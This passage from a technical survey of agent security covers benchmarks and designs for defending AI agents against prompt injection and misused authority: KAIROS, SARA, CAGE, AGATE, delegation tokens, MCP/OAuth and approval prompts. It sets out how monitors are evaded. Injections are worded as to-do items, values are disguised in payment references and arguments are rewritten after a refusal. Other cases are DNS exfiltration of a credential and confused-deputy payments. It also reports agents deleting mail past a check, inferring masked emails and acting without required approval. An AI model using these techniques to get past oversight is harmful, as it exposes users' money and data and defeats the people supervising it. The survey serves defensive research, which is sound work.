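| Progent | 11.5 | 78.2 | 57.6 | 69.2 |
| CaMeL | 0.2 | 38.0 | 40.7 | 37.9 |
| KAIROS | 2.7 | 85.1 | 69.5 | 82.8 |

The combined score multiplies benign utility $U_b$ by the share of attacks that fail:

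$$\text{score} = U_b \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

This formula doesn't account for how much harm an attack does. Someone whose agent handles large transfers might accept CaMeL's low utility for its lower attack success rate, though they would not have needed to in the banking tasks, where no attack succeeded against either system. The successful attacks on KAIROS came from the travel tasks, where 7.9% of attacks succeeded, and the Slack tasks, where 2.9% did.

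In a strict mode that refuses everything the policy would defer, KAIROS completed only 42.7% of benign tasks, about half as many as with the judge, and attack success was about the same. In the normal mode, security also depended on the judge. The test policies contained no rules that forbid anything, so the policy picked out the doubtful effects and the judge made every refusal. A judge that approved all of those effects would have let the attacks through. Hempel and colleagues therefore understate the judge's role in security when they conclude that the policy provides the security, while deferral and the judge recover the utility.

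Without attacks, the policy released 83% of effects by itself, and the judge released all but one of the rest. Under attack, the policy released 72%, and the judge refused more than half of the effects that reached it. The judge raised token use by 17.7% on ordinary tasks and 33.6% under attack. In a separate test of the real boundary, KAIROS added about two milliseconds to each file operation and about one to each network request.

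### Open-ended tasks and adaptive attacks

AgentDojo's tasks take about 3.5 steps on average, with 20 tools available. Tasks in AgentDyn, by Li and colleagues, average 7.1 steps, with 33 tools available. AgentDyn's injections appear only where an outsider could plausibly place them, such as in an advertisement on a web page.

*AutoDojo* changes the attacks instead. AgentDojo's standard attack is a fixed text that presents the injection as an important message, so a defence can score well by recognising that text. In *AutoDojo*, a language model reviews earlier injections and how often each one worked, suggests why some failed, and writes a new one. It gets six rounds for each target. The model is told only which injections succeeded, not which defence is in use.

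Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than fixed ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the injection detector PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. DataFilter, which removes suspicious passages from tool outputs, let through 12.6% of the fixed attacks and 33.4% of the adaptive ones.

Hempel and colleagues ran KAIROS on both benchmarks and took the other figures from the benchmarks' papers. The agent is GPT-4o on AgentDyn and GPT-4o-mini on AutoDojo. All figures are percentages.

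| Defence | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: benign utility | AutoDojo: attack success | AutoDojo: benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 53.3 | 52.4 | 66.7 |
| Spotlighting | 27.6 | 55.0 | 46.8 | 59.6 |
| Sandwiching | 31.2 | 63.3 | 36.3 | 59.6 |
| Injection detector | 0.9 | 0.0 | 15.4 | 47.4 |
| Progent | 1.7 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 63.2 |
| KAIROS | 1.7 | 51.7 | 8.8 | 65.3 |

On AgentDyn, KAIROS is the only defence in the table that stops most attacks and still lets the agent do its job. It does worse when attacks are present, completing 37.1% of tasks compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. This is mainly because later steps depend on effects the monitor has held. For instance, if the monitor stalls a login request, the website never sends the code the agent needs next. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, compared with 62% for two or more.

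KAIROS and Progent did about equally well against adaptive attacks. The attacks that succeeded against KAIROS targeted tasks in which the user delegates authority to a document. They worked because the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's wishes.

*AutoDojo* found the same weakness across many defences by sorting tasks according to how much the user leaves open. "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt" specifies the action but leaves the amount and payee to the file. "Do all the tasks on my to-do list" leaves even the action open. With PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded on 54.2% of tasks like the to-do list, compared with 17.3% of fully specified tasks. When the user asks the agent to follow a list, the attacker can write the injection as another item on it, so a filter for text that looks like an attack has little to detect.

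### Why Progent did worse than in its own paper

Progent stopped about 97% of otherwise successful AgentDojo attacks in its own paper's tests, but only about 76% in tests by Hempel and colleagues.

How each team handled requests for new permissions doesn't explain the gap. Shi and colleagues approved every request automatically. Hempel and colleagues had nobody to approve requests, and they say Progent denies them in that case, which should have made Progent safer.

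The setups also differed in the models and the instructions to the agent. In the original test, GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies. In the later one, GPT-4.1 did both, with a short system prompt written by the testers. Progent depends heavily on its first policy, so a model that writes slightly broader rules would let more attacks through. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since Shi and colleagues tried several models as policy writers and attack success stayed below 5% with all of them. Nobody has published a test that changes one of these factors at a time.

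Li and colleagues found that Progent scores low on AgentDyn because it struggles to assign the right permissions when there are many tools. These errors accumulate over a long task until almost every useful tool is blocked.

### What the KAIROS tests leave open

The benchmarks simulate their tools as objects in a program, so there was no virtual machine boundary to guard. Hempel and colleagues wrote an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor, and the policy specified which argument of each tool contains the destination. The experiments therefore tested KAIROS's decision rule with the information available at the tool layer. They did not test its main advantage, catching a script that bypasses the tools, or its main disadvantage, having to interpret raw network requests.

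Each configuration ran once, so small differences, such as the one between KAIROS and Progent on AutoDojo, may be due to chance. Most of the agents also use older models. Li and colleagues chose earlier models because newer ones were probably trained on the standard attack texts. The newest agent in the KAIROS tests, Qwen3.6-35B, followed 28.3% of injections on AgentDojo without a defence and 1.3% with KAIROS.

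Matching text also fails when the agent disguises a value. An injection could tell the agent to pay an approved supplier and spell out the user's balance in words in the payment reference. The words would match nothing from the bank, so the monitor would release the payment and the supplier would learn the balance. Hempel and colleagues' claims about authorisation do not cover agents that deliberately disguise values. Confinement still holds for such agents, but it only ensures that the payment passes through the monitor.

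### SARA: what prompted a call and what permits it

KAIROS asks where a value came from. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) adds a question about the form in which it arrived. An email address in a contact list is data, while the same address in the sentence "forward the report to this address" is part of a proposed action. The paper's system, SARA, lets tool outputs prompt actions but never lets them grant permission. It sits between the agent and its tools and keeps three records:

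- A contract $K$, written from the user's request alone, lists the effects, operations and targets that the user has allowed.
- A set $F$ contains every action that a tool output has proposed, with its arguments. A separate model reads each output without knowing the user's task and reports whether it urges an action. An entry stays in $F$ until the task ends.
- A history $H$ contains the calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded, with their results.

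Until a tool output urges an action, calls go ahead without a full review. From then on, every call $c$ with a real side effect must pass three tests:

$$\mathrm{Auth}(c) = G(c) \wedge C(c) \wedge A(c).$$

$G$ requires the call to stay within the contract. $C$ requires the objects the call depends on to come from successful earlier steps of the same task. $A$ requires a basis for each argument, which can be the user's request, the history or a harmless default. If an argument first appeared in a proposed action, its later appearance in the history doesn't count as a basis. Otherwise an attacker could propose a recipient in an email, wait for the agent to look the recipient up, and have the lookup result count as the basis.

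For the bill, the outcome can depend on phrasing. Suppose the file lists an amount and an account number, and a separate paragraph contains a request to email the user's other files. The email fails $G$, because the contract covers only a payment. The payment can pass, because the account number is ordinary data from a successful read. But if a genuine bill contains the sentence "Pay £240 to account 12345678", the account number enters $F$ as part of a proposed payment. The user never mentioned that number, so by SARA's rules $A$ should fail and SARA should refuse the payment. SARA would allow the payment if a forged bill only listed the outsider's account. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* does not claim to prevent attacks that work only through data.

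On the usual kinds of injection, SARA did very well. The table shows percentages without and with SARA:

| Agent and benchmark | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 15.79 → 0.06 | 72.46 → 66.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 16.07 → 0.17 | 65.01 → 56.03 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 33.28 → 0.62 | 87.68 → 81.16 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 30.91 → 0.63 | 78.96 → 67.14 |

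CaMeL let through fewer attacks than SARA in three of these four settings, but it reduced benign utility by 16 to 40 percentage points, compared with 6 to 12 for SARA. SARA used about twice as many input tokens as an undefended agent.

With GPT-4o-mini, removing SARA's record of proposed actions raised attack success to between 3.0% and 3.4%, and removing its test of arguments raised it to between 2.5% and 2.7%. Removing the history hardly changed security, but it lowered the share of tasks completed under attack by 10 percentage points on AgentDojo and 13 on AgentDyn, because the agent could no longer use identifiers it had found during the task.

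These figures aren't comparable with those for KAIROS. SARA's version of AgentDyn has 141 ordinary tasks instead of 60, and CaMeL completed 25% to 49% of them, whereas Li and colleagues found that it completed none. The tests of SARA also used only four fixed attack texts and no adaptive attacker. This limited testing matters because language models make SARA's main judgements, and one of them reads the hostile text directly.

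### CAGE: safe for every plausible tool return

A tool output can also be wrong without an attacker. A cached record may be a few seconds old, or a program may attach the wrong source to a number. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) studies permission checks that read a structured record, $z = (s, x)$, where $s$ holds categories such as the source and $x$ holds numbers such as a risk score. An ordinary check tests whether an action $a$ is safe given the record as it stands, while CAGE tests whether $a$ is safe for every record that could plausibly be the correct one.

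The plausible records are those that differ in at most $d$ categories and whose numbers lie within a distance $\varepsilon$:

$$B_{d,\varepsilon}(s,x) = \{(s',x') : D(s,s') \le d,\ \lVert x'-x \rVert \le \varepsilon\}.$$

When the policy is available as code of a suitable form, CAGE allows the action only if

$$\mathrm{Safe}(z',a) = 1 \quad \text{for every } z' \in B_{d,\varepsilon}(z).$$

The checker tries each possible set of categories and checks the whole range of numbers for each. If any combination is unsafe, the action goes to a person for review.

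Delattre and colleagues give an example that shows why checking categories and numbers separately is not enough. An agent proposes to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The score is recorded as coming from a credit check, for which the policy allows scores up to 0.60. It might really come from a sanctions screen, where the limit is 0.52, and it might also be up to 0.10 too low. Either error alone would leave the approval safe, since 0.46 is below 0.52 and 0.56 is below 0.60. But if both are present, the score could be 0.56 and the limit 0.52, so the approval is unsafe. Every recorded score above 0.42 and up to 0.50 passes both separate checks but fails a joint check that allows for both errors at once.

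Delattre and colleagues tested 10,000 records based on real card transactions. In 6,032 of them, the action was safe for the record as it stood but unsafe for some plausible variant. A check of the recorded values allows all of these by definition, and a language model judge allowed 92%. CAGE allowed none when it applied the policy's code directly. A version that learns the policy from examples allowed about 1.5%, because it had not learned the policy exactly.

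CAGE sends many harmless actions for review. On ordinary card transactions, the version that uses the policy's code cleared 57% of decisions without a person, and the learned versions cleared far fewer across the two datasets tested. The guarantee also fails if errors are larger than $\varepsilon$. For repeated transactions on the same card, the values drifted past this limit after about ten seconds, so the record has to be very recent. Delattre and colleagues found policies with source-dependent limits in real software, including French rules on social housing, but did not measure how often the errors occur in deployed agents.

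Injected text can't change CAGE's decision about a given action, because the check never reads free text, though it can still change which action the agent proposes. CAGE doesn't help with the forged bill, since an invented account number is not a small error in a reliable record. It fits the daily limit better. If the record of today's spending, $s$, might be up to £20 too low, a payment of $a$ pounds should go ahead only when

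$$s + 20 + a \le 500.$$

With £250 on record and a bill for £240, the ordinary rule would allow the payment and this one would send it for review.

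## Credentials, delegation and cumulative limits

A bank receives only the payment order and a credential, so it does not know what the user asked for or what bill.txt contained. The user's limits on the payment therefore have to be in the credential, or a checker between the agent and the bank has to enforce them.

### Whose authority a call carries

Surapani and colleagues trace a call through five layers: the user, the operator (the organisation that configures the agent and supplies its credentials), the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tool. For the bill-paying agent, the operator might be the user's employer, and the main agent might hand the payment to a finance sub-agent.

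| Layer | Role in the payment | Authority behind it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Requests the payment | The user's own right to spend from the account |
| Operator | Chooses the tools and sets company policy | The company's right to restrict its agents |
| Main agent | Reads the bill and delegates the payment | The user's, within company policy |
| Sub-agent | Sends the payment order | The part of the user's authority that the main agent passed on |
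| Payment tool | Moves the money | Whatever the credential on the order represents |

Neither agent has any authority of its own. But the credential often identifies only the program that sent the order, so the payment tool can't determine which user or task the order is for. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

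An agent that borrows the user's full session, for instance by working in a logged-in browser, can do anything the user can, and a bank can't tell its payments from the user's. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an agent gains a person's access without the habits that normally limit its use. A person opens one record and chooses what to copy, while an agent can collect every record it can access.

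A short-lived token for the task gives the agent much less access. An authorisation server issues it, usually after the user approves, and it specifies the service that may accept it, the permitted operations and an expiry time. A thief can use it only at that service until it expires. But Surapani and colleagues note that a token may outlast the task or expire partway through, and that a call that was valid as the first step may no longer be valid as the fiftieth.

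*Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 publicly reachable tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and found that 380 lacked OAuth. Most accepted requests with no credential or with a fixed token. In a larger pool of 640 servers, the audit found 687 tools that were advertised as able to run operating system commands and required no authentication.

### Authority may shrink but never grow

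When the main agent delegates the payment, the sub-agent should receive no more authority than the main agent holds. If $G_0$ is the set of actions the user granted and $G_i$ the set available after $i$ handovers, then

$$G_n \subseteq \dots \subseteq G_1 \subseteq G_0.$$

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that no agent in such a chain can cause an effect outside $G_0$ if an enforcement point verifies every handover. This holds because a subset of a subset of $G_0$ is still a subset of $G_0$. A handover may add conditions, such as an earlier expiry, but may not remove any.

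*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes how a service can verify the delegation chain. Each agent signs the token it issues to the next. The service works back from the token it receives, checking at each handover that the signature is genuine, that the new token is no broader than the one before, and that nobody has revoked it. It then checks the policy engine's signature on the original token. It repeats these checks for every request without reusing earlier results. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a system that does comparable checks in about 0.22 milliseconds per handover, so speed is not a serious obstacle.

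A service that checks only the final token can still be a confused deputy. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a payment request. The main agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit. The sub-agent has a valid payment credential, so the payment service authenticates it and makes the payment. Nothing in the token shows that the user never authorised a payment.

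Verifying the whole chain would stop that payment. It would not always help with bill.txt, because the user did authorise a payment in that case. If the grant $G_0$ covers payments of up to £500 to any account, an injected request to pay an outsider £400 stays within it at every handover.

### What MCP and OAuth scopes can express

The 28 July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. Tool servers that agents reach over HTTP should follow OAuth if they support authorisation. Servers that communicate with the harness through standard input and output, typically on the user's own machine, should take credentials from their environment.

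The Model Context Protocol's strictest rules limit where a token works. The harness must name the intended tool server when it requests a token, and the server must reject any token issued for another service. If the tool server then calls a further service, such as a bank, the protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token for that call and forbids passing on the token it received from the harness. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found a second authorisation step, with an outside service, in 68% of the OAuth-enabled servers in a subset of 119.

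Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how an intermediate server can become a confused deputy while obtaining a token. The server uses one fixed identity with the outside service for all its clients. When the user approves that identity, a cookie in their browser records the approval. An attacker can then register their own client and get the user to open a link. The outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker receives a code they can exchange for a token. The current rules therefore require the intermediate server to get the user's consent for each client that registers itself this way.

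What a token permits depends on its scopes, such as "files:read". Suppose an agent with that scope tries to change a file. The server should refuse and name the missing scope, "files:write". The harness can then request a new token. If $S_t$ is the set of scopes it has requested so far and $R_t$ the set the server now asks for, the new request covers

$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup R_t.$$

This lets the agent start with few rights and request more only when an operation needs them. The authorisation server can prompt the user about each increase, but the procedure has no step for giving up a scope after the operation ends, so rights accumulate during a run. Progent's policies, by contrast, shrink unless someone approves an expansion.

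Surapani and colleagues list what ordinary scopes leave out: the purpose of the task, the relevant documents, the permitted recipients, the number of uses, and an expiry tied to the task's completion. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry structured details, so a token could authorise a payment of £240 to one account. Another extension, token exchange, lets a service obtain a token to act on someone's behalf at the next service. The core MCP text doesn't list either extension among the standards it builds on. It does let a server determine the required scopes from a call's arguments, so a bank could define a scope for a single payment, but there is no shared vocabulary for such scopes. MCP also covers only the step from harness to tool server, not a chain of agents.

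### A ceiling set by the data's owner

Millstone and colleagues at Redpanda Data put the missing limits in a checker between the agent and the service. In their example, an agent has to summarise the issues in one engineering project, but its credential can read many projects. Whoever is responsible for the data writes an owner policy, which sets the most that any agent may do with the credential. A separate policy for each agent can narrow this limit but not widen it.

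A call passes through the checker as follows:

1. The platform attaches the agent's identity to the call, outside the arguments that the agent writes.
2. A connector translates the call into an action on specific records and fields.
3. The checker refuses the call unless an owner rule permits it. The agent's policy can then refuse it or hold it for an outside decision.
4. The checker narrows the request, for example to one project, and sends it with a credential that the agent never holds.
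5. The checker removes forbidden records and fields from the response and masks sensitive text before the model reads anything.

Let $T(C)$ be the exchanges that the credential allows, $T(S)$ those that the owner policy allows, and $T(S,A)$ those that remain after the agent's policy. Every exchange $t$ that takes place satisfies

$$t \in T(C) \cap T(S,A), \qquad T(S,A) \subseteq T(S).$$

The guarantee works because the checker always keeps the strictest limit. If the agent requests 50 records, the owner allows 100 and the agent's policy allows 20, the agent gets at most $\min(50, 100, 20) = 20$. The checker also joins filters with "and" and keeps only the fields that both policies allow. Adding a restriction can therefore never widen access, and the order of the restrictions doesn't matter. An agent with no policy of its own gets all the access the owner allows, so the guarantee holds only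 if agents cannot drop their identities.

*AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, approves an action if any one of the agent's policies allows it, so adding a policy can give the agent more authority. It requires a human to authorise changes that broaden an agent's permissions.

Millstone and colleagues tested their checker on 71 tasks with simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. The agents ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and its mini version, and on two from Anthropic, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. The researchers mainly compared agents that had six data-handling rules in their prompt to the same agents with the checker added. All figures are percentages of trials.

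| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |
| Exact protected value in the final answer | 27.5 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Any of these failures | 63.3 | 57.6 | 0.2 |
| Agent did what the user asked | 83.2 | 79.1 | 60.9 |
| Agent did the permitted work safely | 19.1 | 22.0 | 58.9 |

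The rules in the prompt mostly made the agents leave protected data out of their answers after reading it. The checker kept that data from reaching the model at all. An attacking language model that adapted to the agents' replies over several turns caused a failure in 74.9% of runs without the checker and 0.9% with it. The 57.4-point gap in the table overstates the average benefit because some scenarios had more tasks than others. With every scenario weighted equally, the checker reduced the failure rate by 41.2 percentage points.

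The fall in completed requests, from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly reflects the choice of tasks. Twelve of the 71 tasks included a request that the policy was meant to refuse or hold, and these counted as incomplete. On the 54 tasks where the policy narrowed a request or response, agents completed 71.7%. Only five tasks needed no intervention, which is too few to estimate how often the checker would obstruct ordinary work.

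The checker did not prevent every leak. In four trials, an agent worked out a hidden email address from a visible name and the company's usual address format. In another, an agent filtered records by a masked email field and reported how many matched: two for "@partner", then one each for "yara" and "singh". The policy permitted every query and hid every address, but the counts together revealed information about the people in the records.

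### Permitted actions that add up

Payments add up in the same way. Suppose the bill-paying agent may pay up to £500 at a time to approved accounts, with no daily limit. A faulty tool reports a timeout after each successful payment, so the agent keeps paying the same £240 bill. Each payment is under the £500 limit, so no check refuses it. The table compares this per-payment limit with the payment program's daily limit and with permission for a single payment.

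| Attempt | Total if all attempts succeed | £500 per payment | £500 per day | Permission for one payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £240 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 | £480 | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| 3 | £720 | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| 100 | £24,000 | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

If an agent tries to pay a £240 bill 100 times, the user spends £24,000 under the per-payment limit, £480 under the daily limit and £240 under a permission for one payment. The daily limit caps the loss but still lets the agent pay the bill twice.

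*RATION* (2026) uses a language model to extract limits from the user's request, and distinguishes a limit on one action from a limit on the total. The model's instructions forbid adding restrictions the request does not state. The request "Pay the bill in bill.txt" states neither kind of limit, so a daily limit has to come from a standing rule.

Delegation can defeat a daily spending limit even when no token grants more authority than the one it came from. If the main agent may spend £500 a day and gives each of ten sub-agents a token with the same limit, together the sub-agents can spend £5,000 a day. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agents' identities and delegation, a token's budget limits spending under that token only, and the program running the agents has to track the total. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that narrower tokens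 are not enough because two sub-agents can hold the same right when only one use of it remains, and inspecting their tokens can't show which of them may use it.

If the parent's budget is $b$ and the sub-agents receive $b_1, \dots, b_k$, the rule has to be

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} b_j \le b,$$

not merely $b_j \le b$ for each one. *Concordat* (2026) enforces this by deducting each sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with £500 could have handed over −£100 and been left with £600. The developers fixed this in the next version. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) instead has sub-agents draw on their parent's budget. A shared budget needs a counter that every agent's requests reach, while a divided one can leave one sub-agent short of money that another isn't using.

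Timing matters too. If two payments of £300 arrive together and the checker looks up the day's total before recording either, both pass and the agent spends £600. AESP therefore reserves the money when it approves a payment. With $s$ pounds spent and $r$ pounds reserved, a new payment of $a$ pounds passes only if

$$s + r + a \le 500.$$

AESP releases a reservation only if it never signed the payment, because an agent could still send a signed payment. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) links each user confirmation to one stored record. A retry uses the same record, even in a new session, so the false timeouts described above would not cause a second payment.

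Reads are harder to limit, because information has no unit like the pound. A cap on the number of records would prevent an agent from copying a whole database, but the agent that filtered by email address needed only three counts. Millstone and colleagues suggest less precise counts, minimum group sizes and query limits that account for earlier queries, but they tested none of these. Their design includes a rule for cumulative limits, but the released program does not run it.

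### Gaps in current architectures

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and proposed seven requirements for authorising agents. They rated three arrangements against the requirements: MCP with OAuth inside one organisation, Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, and a hypothetical workflow in which an agent in one organisation delegates to an agent in another.

| Requirement | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents | Two organisations |
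|---|---|---|---|
| Each call traces back through a verified chain | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Delegation is explicit | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Authority only shrinks | None | None | None |
| Cumulative use has a limit | None | None | None |
| Authority expires and is revocable | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| An independent check precedes each call | Substantial | Substantial | None |
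| Records are tamper-resistant and name a person | Partial | Substantial | None |

Some of these ratings look generous. Bedrock scores "substantial" for tracing calls, although its records identify the agent's role and not the person it acts for. It fails on shrinking authority because an agent that helps another works under permissions the operator gave to a role, not a reduced share of what the user delegated. Delegation between organisations fails on this too, because the receiving service may use different names for permissions, in which case it can't check whether one grant is narrower than another.

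Cumulative limits are the biggest gap. Surapani and colleagues found that none of ten families of mechanisms fully met this requirement. They are mainly concerned with what an agent can learn by combining permitted reads. For example, an assistant with access to a calendar, locations, emails and contacts may infer a relationship that none of those sources discloses on its own. The spending counters described above don't address this.

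### AGATE: remembering earlier steps

In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to stop attacks made of steps that each look ordinary. In their opening example, a maintenance guide contains instructions for an agent to read a "deployment check" value from a local file and put it in a DNS record, part of the internet's public address book. The value is really the server's credential, so whoever controls the domain can read it. The agent is allowed to take both steps, and neither looks malicious.

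AGATE keeps three kinds of records between steps:

- Grants record what the operator or user has approved. An approval covers one session and one exact set of arguments, and by default it lasts 30 minutes and allows three uses. Operators can also issue broader grants in advance, with limits on each amount and on the total.
- Source records contain file paths and fragments of text that the agent has read. Before data leaves a protected area, AGATE compares it with these records. In the DNS example, it could match the credential to the file it came from.
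- An effect ledger lists recent operations and their targets. Repeating one that crosses a protected boundary requires a new approval, even if the grant has uses left.

A three-use limit alone would let a £240 payment go through three times, for a total of £720. The ledger should catch the second payment, but it would also stop a genuine second bill from the same supplier until someone approved it. Text that the agent reads cannot create a grant. In one test, a memory file contained a false claim that the user had permanently authorised refunds. AGATE refused the refund request when the operator had not approved any tools in advance.

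Separate records of steps did not stop every attack. In a test of cleaning a simulated mailbox, AGATE refused a request because of where its data came from. The agent then rewrote the arguments so that the text no longer matched, and a call to permanently delete the mail went through. AGATE's design includes decoding disguised text, but the tests did not establish that this was active.

The evidence that AGATE prevents attacks is limited. The targeted call occurred in all 12 business scenarios on a platform where AGATE could only record actions, and in two of them on a platform where it could block actions. Those two calls were the deletion and a legitimate message. But the platforms also differed in other ways, so AGATE may not account for the whole difference in results. The DNS attack ran without AGATE, and Zhang and colleagues only worked out how their checks would apply to it.

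AGATE also refused at least one harmless action in six of 11 ordinary file-processing scenarios, most often because the agent was reusing text from a file. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of these tasks failed as a result.

AGATE counts spending separately for each grant. Two grants that each allow £500 in total would let the agent spend £1,000 without breaking either limit. To enforce one daily total, the operator needs a single counter, like the one in the payment program, that every payment must go through, whichever grant or sub-agent it comes from.

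## Decisions left to a person or a second model

When a bill names an account the user has never paid, the payment program's list can't show whether the account is genuine. The program can refuse to pay, or it can pass the decision to someone who may know more. Agents usually ask the user through an approval prompt, but increasingly a second language model decides instead.

### What an approval covers

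The protection an approval step gives depends on what triggers the request, what the approver sees, which actions approval permits and how long the permission lasts.

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code at first let the agent read freely but needed the user's approval before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. But between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to anything. In one, Claude Code loaded a project's settings and ran a command they contained before asking whether the user trusted the folder.

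An approval prompt can also show a command without making its effect clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the user approved a command without useful information about its effect. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code that script contains to run.

For the bill, the payment program could word its request in two ways:

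| | Vague prompt | Specific prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Allow payment?" | "Pay £240 to account 12345678? You have never paid this account. The number comes from bill.txt, not from your request." |
| What the user can check | Nothing | The number, against an earlier invoice or with the supplier |
| What a yes permits | Unclear, perhaps any payment | This amount to this account |
| When the permission ends | Unclear | After one payment |

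The specific prompt would have the same wording for a genuine bill and a forged one, so the user still has to check the details it points out. More detail can also give users false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 participants found an agent's errors faster with a better display of its work, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

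Many products let the user answer a permission request with "always" as well as "once". In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way to withdraw access to a folder within a session, and old sessions kept their access when the user reopened them. The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but the chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, and its logs marked that call as needing no approval.

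### How people decide

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026); an earlier figure was 93%. Most requests are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and these rates don't prove that users are careless. The same users' 39% rejection rate for plans is more telling. A plan describes a whole course of action, which may be easier to judge than a single command.

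Anthropic also measured how often people catch a dangerous request. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even fresh reviewers missed five in six. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user, so real users may miss fewer. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which supported its decision to replace most prompts with a model. But *Are You Sure?* (2026) also found poor detection, with users noticing only 7.3% of attacks in a medical task, the one they had rated riskiest.

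People do better when the prompt is in plain language, though not well enough to rely on. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action itself. For another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

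| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Model refers doubtful actions to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| User's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The model in the second arrangement referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so a person approved every one that went ahead. In the third, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some participants joined after random assignment had ended. After correction for multiple comparisons, the gap between the first and third arrangements was statistically reliable, but the gap between the second and third was not.

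Claude Code users often avoid deciding whether to approve each action. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Of 290 reports of file damage, 80 involved automatic approval.

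With a sandbox, an agent needs to ask for permission less often, but it still doesn't get unlimited access. In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can write only to the working directory and contact only approved servers, and the user gets a prompt when it tries to go further. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this cut prompts by 84% in internal use. But if users' attention recovers only to the level of a fresh tester, they will still approve most of the dangerous requests that remain.

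### How many organisations still require sign-off

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said their organisations now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Although 84% claimed to know how AI systems access their data, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. Many of these organisations therefore let agents take some actions without prior human approval and cannot fully reconstruct them afterwards.

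Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, adds that Illumio sponsored the survey, which covered 10 markets. The company sells tools that restrict which systems can communicate, so it benefits if readers conclude that access limits are too weak. The answers are also respondents' own estimates. Even so, 26% said they were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision. An agent with that power is part of the trusted computing base for every rule those permissions enforce.

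The trend is mixed. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. So large a fall in one month may partly reflect who answered, and the question covers only one risky kind of action, so the result doesn't contradict Illumio's finding.

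### A second model as the approver

In August 2026, Anthropic made a model judge, which it calls auto mode, the default approver for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that a later release extended this to every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles an action:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits to files inside the project. The judge never receives these.
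2. For most other actions, the judge gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the judge considers the same action again, this time reasoning before it decides.
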